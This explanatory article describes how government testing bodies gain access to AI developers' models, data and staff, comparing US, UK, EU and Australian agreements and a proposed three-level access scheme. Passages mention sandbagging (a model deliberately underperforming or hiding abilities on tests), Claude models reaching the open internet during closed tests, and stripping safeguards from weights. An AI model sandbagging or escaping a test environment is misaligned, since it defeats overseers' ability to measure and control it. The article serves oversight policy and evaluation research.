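# Access agreements that let a public body use an AI developer's evaluation infrastructure

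## What evaluation infrastructure is and how a public body comes to use it

In AI evaluation, an access agreement lets one party test AI models using another party's equipment, data and staff. The borrower is usually a public body, such as a government testing institute or a regulator, and the lender is usually a developer, a company that trains and releases advanced models. These agreements exist because a commercial model is a very large file of numbers that runs on computers under its developer's control, and before release nobody outside the company can use it without the developer's help. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid must therefore get the resources to test it from the company that made it. Those resources, from the model itself to the engineers who understand it, make up the evaluation infrastructure.

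It can take months for a public body to get access. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, previewed a model called Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. In late May the company proposed giving access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), months of wrangling over the type and scope of access followed, and the White House restricted foreign use of the model for part of that time. The EU could not confirm until September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 existed by then, but ENISA did not get access to it.

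### The public bodies

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it signed its May 2026 agreements with developers as CAISI, the name used here. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put its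 budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research body within the British government and cannot compel developers to do anything, but it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

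The AI Office is the regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Before then, the EU had a law and an office but still depended on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested Mythos, with no law behind it. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested this was because UK AISI had a track record while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". He also suggested that a developer might want only the best testers, to limit paperwork and the risk of leaks.

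### The parts of the infrastructure

A tester needs access to more than the model itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, lists the kinds of thing an evaluator may need to access: the model's outputs, its internals (to read or alter), its settings, the data used to train and test it, the tools around it, and the hardware. The study covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, but a public body needs the same things, and it also needs people.

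Before a model is released, only its developer has its checkpoints, the copies saved at successive points in training. Testers who want to find dangers before the public uses a model usually work on one of these checkpoints. If training continues afterwards, they can judge how far their findings apply to the finished product only if the developer tells them what has changed. But anyone can download and run a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are openly published, so CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without borrowing anyone's infrastructure.

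Released models come with refusals and filters that can hide their capabilities from a tester. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns about the filter but not whether the model could have given a correct answer. Testers can avoid this problem with a reduced-safeguard model, a version with those protections weakened or removed. Developers frequently supply CAISI with such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A public body without one can try to trick the ordinary model into answering, but if that fails, it can't tell whether the model is incapable of answering or the tester needed a better trick. Developers have reason to guard these versions closely, because a stolen copy would give a criminal the information the filters block.

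A test environment is the simulated computer, network or workplace in which a model acts during a test. Public bodies can build some of these themselves. UK AISI has a simulated 32-step network attack, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* states that the Mythos preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. An outsider will find it harder to reproduce the developer's own set-up, with the tools, instructions and filters that the model will have in real use. Keeping the model inside the environment is also difficult. Anthropic has reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, and an agency that builds its own environment has fewer engineers to prevent this.

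Evaluation infrastructure also includes task sets, which are the questions and exercises, and graders, the software that marks the answers. A public body has most reason to own these parts. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments need tests of their own because models learn the widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound, because a model that has met the questions in training can score well from memory. The main cost of making a test is expert labour. DualChem, which Scale and CAISI made together, has 600 chemistry questions with both innocent and harmful uses; specialists selected them and reviewers at doctoral level checked them. A public body may still want the developer's own task sets and results, if only to check the developer's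 claims.

Monitoring records show what a model did when the company's own staff used it, which actions the monitoring software flagged, and when somebody intervened. They have no substitute, because an outsider can write a new chemistry test but cannot recreate what happened inside a company last month. Some private evaluators now have access to such records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under agreements OpenAI announced with four of these evaluators in 2026, Apollo Research gets training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions.

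Computing power and staff are scarce because they cost money. When a tester only sends questions to a model, the developer's servers do the work. To examine the model's internals, the tester must either copy the weights to the public body's machines, where they could be stolen, or work on the developer's machines. The developer's staff matter because they know how the model was trained and can tell a real finding from a fault in the test. A public body that receives the model but can't talk to them has to guess at both. OpenAI's four evaluators may talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

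### Black-box and white-box access

How deep the access goes is a separate question from which parts are on loan. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. White-box access also opens its internal workings: the weights, and the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer. (Researchers have proposed grades in between.)

How much access a tester needs depends on what the tester wants to know. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, writes in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination. Several organisations that sent comments to NTIA thought testing for the misuse of advanced AI required much more. One argued that auditors must be able to do anything that someone who had stolen the model's architecture and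 parameters could do. Hurel and colleagues also cite work by Stephen Casper and others on how black-box testers may mistake the cause of what they observe because they lack the context of a model's design.

It is easy to confuse what a developer has lent a tester with how far the tester can see into it. A tester with black-box access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards can learn a good deal about what the model can do but very little about why. Another tester may have white-box access to a model that has been on sale for a year. When a developer announces "deep access", it is worth asking about both.

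### Who lends to whom

In most of the agreements, a developer lends infrastructure to a public body rather than the reverse. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, because the public body is examining the developer.

Public bodies also lend testing resources to developers. Governments keep some of what they know about weapons and hostile hackers secret, so a developer that wants to test for such dangers needs the government's help. Even without secret knowledge, a public body can hold a test that no developer has seen. In July 2026, for example, NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on data exclusive to it (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Executive Order 14409, also of 2026, involves lending in both directions. National-security agencies build a classified test of models' skill at cyberattack, and the government asks participating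 developers to hand over any model that meets the threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners first receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise could catch a mistake.

Finally, one public body can borrow evaluation infrastructure from another. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that in April 2026 the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, was learning something about how Mythos worked through talks with Anthropic but could not test it, while UK AISI had already run its own tests. An agency in that position might do better to ask UK AISI for access than Anthropic, provided that UK AISI's terms with Anthropic allow it to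 share. Within the United States, evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an August 2026 memorandum on AI work between NIST and the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The best-known precedent is a military one, the Berlin Plus arrangements, under which the European Union can use NATO's assets. A public lender does not usually stand to lose money from the borrower's findings, though it may have political reasons to refuse.

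### Four legal instruments

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation. It can name contacts, set out purposes and record how each side intends to treat the other's secrets, but a court will not usually enforce it. The parties keep to it because of what they would lose by falling out. As with any voluntary arrangement, either side can stop cooperating. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without a pre-release test by UK AISI, and ITPro noted that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. The British government did not criticise Anthropic directly, and it had no obvious means of putting pressure on the company.

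A cooperative research agreement has more law in it. The American form is the CRADA, the cooperative research and development agreement, which the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines as an agreement between federal laboratories and outside parties for specified research. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without repayment, but no money. The partner may contribute any of these, and money too. Much of the statute concerns secrets and inventions:

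- The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner.
- Joint results that would count as such secrets, had they come from the partner, can stay protected for up to five years, even against freedom-of-information requests. An agency can authorise up to 30 years in total if the results could reasonably need that long to reach the market.
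- The partner may keep title to inventions that its own employees make, and normally gives the government a free licence to use them.

This suits a developer that wants to protect its secrets more than a tester who hopes to publish. The statute does not require anyone to sign an agreement or penalize a partner that withholds a model, although a particular agreement could add a penalty. Scale's partnership with CAISI is a working CRADA in which the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements with developers does not specify whether they are also CRADAs.

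The definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts, so an American laboratory that wants to pay for access must buy it through ordinary procurement. A paid contract gives the buyer a promise that a court can enforce and a remedy if the seller does not deliver. An ordinary commercial account with a developer is already such a contract, but it covers only the released product with its safeguards on, and the terms of service may forbid the probing a tester wants to do. NTIA counts liability for breaking such terms among the main risks of outside research. A specially written contract could also cover unreleased models and monitoring records, but public examples are hard to find, and developers are not obliged to sell this access.

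Only statutory power lets a public body act without the developer's consent. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) sets out the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Fines back these powers. Months before the powers took effect, a Commission spokesperson promised in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that they would secure access to Mythos "if needed". It is hard to judge whether they helped. ENISA had Mythos 5 within six weeks of the powers taking effect, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement", the American restrictions had complicated the talks, and ENISA is a separate body from the AI Office. Lena also points out that, even when a public body has a legal right to test a model, developers still partly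 define what counts as safe and what counts as a conclusive test, and no rule makes them disclose that these are choices.

### The evidence

Many of the agreements are unpublished. NIST announced the May 2026 agreements in a short press release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it. Outsiders often know only that an agreement exists and a few of its terms.

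The evidence on how access agreements work is mixed. Laws and published agreements show what a party may demand, but seldom whether it has done so. Announcements and press reports cover more cases, but only include the terms that someone chose to mention. Researchers have studied what conditions a good agreement would contain and run experiments on whether deeper access changes what testers find. Evaluators who worked on developers' systems have reported what they were given and what they lacked. The longest record comes from outside AI, from regulators that relied on companies' own tests and international bodies that borrowed each other's staff and equipment. It covers decades of dependence between lender and borrower, which no AI agreement can yet offer, but evidence from aviation or military headquarters may be a poor guide to AI models.

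## What the agreements and laws say

The three memoranda that Britain has signed with AI developers are public, as is the EU AI Act. Neither CAISI nor its partners appear to have published the text of any American agreement, so outsiders have to rely on press releases and remarks to reporters.

### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The announcement doesn't define a major model, so a developer could presumably decide that a modest update didn't count. It also doesn't set a minimum number of days for testing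 before release or specify which version the testers would get.

The institute also planned to research testing methods with the two companies and to suggest improvements to their models, in collaboration with UK AISI. The developers would therefore receive the findings, but the announcement contains no commitment to publish them. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

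After the change of president in January 2025, CAISI renegotiated both agreements. NIST attributes this to the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 policy programme. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the two partnerships as "ongoing" and reflecting "updated MOUs". So at least these two still seem to be memoranda of understanding rather than research agreements under the CRADA statute.

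Outsiders cannot check what the renegotiation changed without the texts of the agreements. The two announcements give some indication, though each administration emphasized its own priorities. The 2024 announcement focuses on safety research and names the British institute as a partner. The May 2026 announcement focuses on national security and "the state of international AI competition", and does not mention the British institute. Unlike the earlier announcement, it also covers models with reduced safeguards, testing in classified environments, and participation by evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The 2024 memoranda may already have allowed some of this.

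The May announcement was about new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Like the earlier two, they cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. This number is hard to interpret because NIST does not list the models, and several of the evaluations may concern the same one. It also cannot be compared with UK AISI's total, which counts models rather than evaluations.

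According to the announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to do if CAISI finds a dangerous ability in its model. CAISI also drafted the agreements with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. Flexible terms spare both sides a renegotiation whenever a new kind of model appears, but they give CAISI less to cite when a developer withholds something.

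According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier laboratory now takes part. That depends on whether Meta counts as major, since the announcement does not mention it.

CAISI's own position is not very secure either. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that the centre had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would grant it. A previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that staff have since been informally sending their reports to a White House office. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a technical agency has to consider who else will see the results.

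The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides went to court. The dispute gave Anthropic more reason than most developers to consider leaving its agreement with CAISI, but it renegotiated the agreement instead. Perhaps the testing relationship is separate from the politics, or perhaps Anthropic could not risk leaving while it was in a dispute with another part of the government.

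### The British memoranda

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda are short and cover the whole relationship between the government and each company. Model testing takes up a paragraph or less in each.

The clause in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides, through Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI, to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but does not mention access to models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. The two sides will collaborate to understand and reduce risks, but even sharing technical information is optional, since the collaboration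 "may include expanding the existing partnership" with UK AISI to take in a programme for it.

Only the third text has an access clause. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the joint research involves Google DeepMind "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". The company will also exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. This is an advance on the other two memoranda, but the key terms are vague. "Technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary account to the model weights, and it is unclear who UK AISI has priority over. The clause doesn't mention unreleased models, so a developer could arguably honour it by giving UK AISI a good connection to each new model on the day of its public release.

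All three agreements are "voluntary, not legally binding", and do not affect any binding agreements. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, while the other two have no end date.

The reference to binding agreements may be important because the Anthropic and OpenAI texts both mention an existing partnership with UK AISI without setting out its terms. Someone must have settled which version of a model the testers get, how long they have and who may read the results, whether in a separate contract or by habit. Britain has therefore published its memoranda but not the terms on which it tests. The American announcements have no agreement attached, but they contain more detail about the testing than the British texts do.

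Most of each memorandum concerns what else the company might do for the country. Google DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to build a version of its Gemini model around England's national curriculum. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's scheme for new data centres. DSIT therefore also hopes for products and investment from the companies whose models it tests. It guarded against one form of this conflict of interest with a clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum, which provides that signing will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. No similar clause protects the independence of the tests.

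Anthropic has a comparable arrangement with Australia, set out in a memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published in April. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, but "is not intended to have legal effect". The institute could cite it to ask for a meeting, but it would be a weak basis for requesting access to a model.

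The wording of the agreements has poorly predicted whether models are tested before release. OpenAI's memorandum has no access clause, yet UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without such a test, which broke no published term.

Governments outside the agreement can also interrupt it. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had changed its mind by 11 October. The request may explain why Anthropic omitted UK AISI in September. If so, it is odd that OpenAI let the institute test Astra at around the same time, unless the request came later or OpenAI did not feel bound by it. The reversal allowed the companies to share models again without entitling Britain to access. The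 British memoranda have no clause for cases where a developer's own government tells it not to share.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers that do not depend on a developer's agreement, and the Commission usually begins by requesting documents. Article 91 lets it require a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, along with any further information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its own work. Before a formal request is sent, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

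The AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model, but it must first consult the Board, a body of representatives of the member states, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The Act allows an evaluation if the information obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance. It also allows one to investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert.

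Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The people authorised to represent the company must then provide what the Commission requested. None of the published memoranda sets a deadline of this kind.

Under Article 92, the European Commission may ask for access to a model through an API, the connection by which one program sends inputs to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code shows how the developer built and ran the model, but not what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights. The Act left the detail to an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted as Regulation 2026/1755.

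The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts, the protection of confidential information and the conduct of proceedings that may end in a fine. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* lists the means of access in the consultation draft as APIs, source code, model weights and infrastructure. The law firm CMS took "infrastructure" to mean the infrastructure that hosts the model. If that list survived the consultation, the Commission can demand white-box access, which none of the published memoranda expressly grants. It could also get round refusals and filters, because a skilled team with the weights can usually remove a model's safeguards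 without the developer's help.

The Commission can have independent experts carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf, according to a recital to the Act (one of the numbered explanations before the articles) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission may draw these experts from the scientific panel or elsewhere, and the draft regulation included criteria for their independence and an open selection procedure. The independence criteria will be hard to apply because many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for private evaluators that have agreements with the developers. A strict test could exclude some of the best candidates.

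Once the Commission has findings, it may request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if it shows that a provider intentionally or negligently refused access to a model, ignored a demand for documents, gave misleading answers, disregarded a measure under Article 93, or breached its other duties under the Act. It must first send its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase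 the fine. The draft regulation allowed interim measures in urgent cases.

These powers are strong on paper, but they have two weaknesses. First, a fine punishes a provider for refusing access but does not give testers access to the model. The weights stay on the provider's computers, often outside Europe, until the provider hands them over or lets the testers in, and a company that expects a very damaging result might prefer to pay the fine. Second, the Act's duties fall mainly on companies that place models on the European market, so the power to evaluate is best suited to released models. It is doubtful that the Commission could use Article 92 to demand an early checkpoint of a model that its developer has not yet offered to anyone in Europe.

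There is little public sign that the Commission has used the powers since 2 August 2026, although it has put the implementing regulation into force. ENISA obtained Mythos 5 through negotiation instead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 June an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, more than three months before it could confirm any testing. A formal request under Article 92 would have come with a deadline, though Anthropic might have spent those months contesting the request.

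### The White House Accord and American legislation

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check that the safeguards work, an outside assessor, and a board committee to oversee all three.

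The Accord's only provision that involves access is the one on outside assessment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord as saying that each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The Accord gives no public body the right to test anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories will meet to set standards among themselves.

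The private assessors under the Accord are to check whether a company would notice and deal with a problem, whereas CAISI tests what a model can do. For that the assessors need monitoring records and conversations with staff, which the announcements about CAISI do not mention. The Accord's signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which deals with transparency and security testing. If a law requires only that a model be evaluated, the developer might comply by hiring a private firm rather than letting the government evaluate it.

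California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks, including their use of outside assessors. They must also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's emergency office. The signed law does not give the state a right to test the models.

### The terms side by side

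| Instrument | Who can ask | For what | When | Secrecy | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 (known from announcements) | CAISI; evaluators from other agencies may join | Major new models, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | Terms unpublished; classified testing possible | No known penalty |
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 (full text) | UK AISI | Continued research collaboration; no access clause | No time stated | No clause | Nothing; not binding |
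| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 (full text) | UK AISI | Possible sharing of technical information; no access clause | No time stated | No clause | Nothing; not binding |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 (full text) | UK AISI | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | For 36 months; no mention of release | Data-protection law only | Nothing; not binding |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 (full text) | Bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute | Technical exchanges; no access clause | No time stated | No clause | Nothing; no legal effect |
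| EU AI Act, Article 91 (full text) | The Commission, also at the scientific panel's request | Documents and information | By a deadline in the request | Duty on officials to protect trade secrets | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (full text) | The Commission, or experts acting for it | The model, through an API, source code or other means | By a deadline in the request; doubtful before release | As for Article 91, with further rules in the 2026 regulation | The same fine |
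| White House Accord, September 2026 (full text) | No public body; each company works with an outside assessor | Checks on controls, monitoring and detection | No time stated | No known clause | No legal penalty |

The secrecy column has the least in it. The published memoranda contain almost nothing on who may see an unreleased model, where the testers will keep their notes or what they may publish, all of which a developer will want to know before lending the model. Either the parties have settled these questions in unpublished documents, or they are relying on trust. Writing about the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

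### Voluntary or compulsory access

Developers have mostly argued for agreements. When OpenAI signed its memorandum in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed testing before release and said it was important that this happen "at the national level" (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). California was then considering SB-1047, a safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted the remark as an indirect criticism of the bill and noted that breaking the state law would have brought penalties, while breaking a voluntary memorandum would not. The governor vetoed the bill a month later. Altman may still be right about testing, but the national approach he preferred carried no penalties at the time, which is a reason to assess the arguments separately from the people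 who make them.

Agreements can give public bodies access sooner than laws can. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 but could not enforce the power to evaluate models until August 2026. The American institute had agreements with two leading developers within three months of the Act's adoption. UK AISI, with no legal power, tested Mythos months before ENISA could. Agreements are also easier to adapt when the models change, which is presumably why CAISI wanted flexible ones.

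Supporters also expect a willing developer to provide more than a law could compel. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued in NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* that CAISI has technical and national-security expertise that complements the company's own testing. A developer that believes this has a self-interested reason to send its best engineers and to prepare a reduced-safeguard model properly. A developer under compulsion might hand over only what the request covers and have its lawyers answer the questions.

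Developers' voluntary cooperation lasts only as long as their interest in it. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways Executive Order 14409's voluntary review could miss dangers: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and the review could be too short. Bargaining has already affected the review's length. The original draft of the order provided for up to 90 days of government access before release, according to CGTN (2026). Technology companies pressed for 14 days, and the final order has 30. Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, called the result an "important step forward". Thirty days may be enough, but the parties reached that number by compromise rather than by estimating how long good tests take.

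Voluntary arrangements also tend to be secret, which makes their defenders' claims hard to check. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at an August White House meeting agreed to the framework under that order, and that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The public doesn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it secretive. The British memoranda show that voluntary agreements need not be secret, but a company that is free to leave is in a good position to insist on secrecy.

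The clearest supporters of compulsion are the European Parliament and the governments of the member states, which adopted the AI Act. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers' compliance "should be enforceable", with measures up to the withdrawal of a model. The sponsors of the American bills for mandatory evaluation take a similar position. Under an agreement, the developer can choose which version of a model to lend and what to leave out, and it can stop lending when the results become embarrassing. Article 92 of the Act lets a regulator specify the model and the means of access, and a provider that stops cooperating still owes a fine.

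This argument is strongest on exit and weaker on choice, because a regulator can only demand what it knows exists. An official can't request an internal checkpoint that behaves worse than the released model, or a monitoring record, if nobody outside the developer has heard of it. The structured dialogue is meant to help by letting the AI Office ask about internal testing before it requests access, but the developer supplies the answers.

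Mandatory arrangements do not always last longer than voluntary ones. PPC Land describes the review under Executive Order 14409 as a close, voluntary copy of a mandatory Biden-era requirement, which the Trump administration revoked on its first day in office. The memoranda of August 2024 survived the same change of government, with some changes. The mandatory requirement rested on an executive order, which the next president could cancel alone, whereas a statute such as the AI Act is much harder to undo. The comparison therefore suggests only that a mandatory scheme can be as fragile as a memorandum when it has not been enacted by a legislature.

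Voluntary agreements have the better record so far, since the known government tests of unreleased models seem to have taken place under them. But that record comes largely from a period when both the developers and their own government wanted the tests. The Mythos 5.1 release and the American request to bypass UK AISI are early examples of what happens when one of them does not, and Britain had no law it could use to respond to either. A law like the AI Act could provide legal powers over released models, while agreements continued to govern the daily work. Testing before release, when a public body's findings can do the most good, would still depend largely on the developer's consent.

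## Conditions of use proposed by researchers and expert groups

Several groups have proposed terms that would fill the gaps in the published memoranda. Their proposals are mainly for private evaluators such as METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, but a government institute has to settle the same questions with a developer.

### Three levels of access

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act, agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not describe that access in any detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, after reviewing published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models, and consulting experts. Each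 level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get about it and how long they have.

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including checkpoints, a reduced-safeguard model, the model's written reasoning and a switch for the filters; basic facts about training and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Misuse of the unfiltered model; leaks of ways round the safeguards |
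| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word and the filters' responses; details of tools, settings and internal test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable upper estimate of the model's abilities, and how its safeguards hold up under targeted attack | Clues to the model's size and design; the data and tricks that undid its safety training |
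| AL3 | All of AL2, plus white-box access; the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate, including abilities that the model hides | The weights themselves; the developer's training methods |

With AL1, as with other black-box testing, a model may fail at a dangerous task only because the tester prompted it poorly. The model's written reasoning helps because it can show that the model is refusing a task it knows how to do.

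AL2 gives the tester better methods for the same problem. The tester can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of a dangerous task. If a few examples bring out the skill, the model probably had most of it already. The tester can also see the probabilities behind each word, which saves time because one run shows the chance of a wrong answer without asking the question a hundred times. This works best for short answers, and testers still have to repeat tasks that involve hours of work with tools. Developers are wary of sharing these probabilities because they can help an outsider work out the model's size and parts of its design.

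At AL3, testers can look inside the model for signs of lying, or change its internal numerical values partway through a task to see whether a hidden ability appears. They may also catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Best practice depends on what developers already do, so the standard will be low if most developers give evaluators little access. Developers had not given evaluators enough time to meet even AL1, the level matched to best practice. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and no developer appeared to have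 given anyone more than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach", because evaluators can use most of its tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

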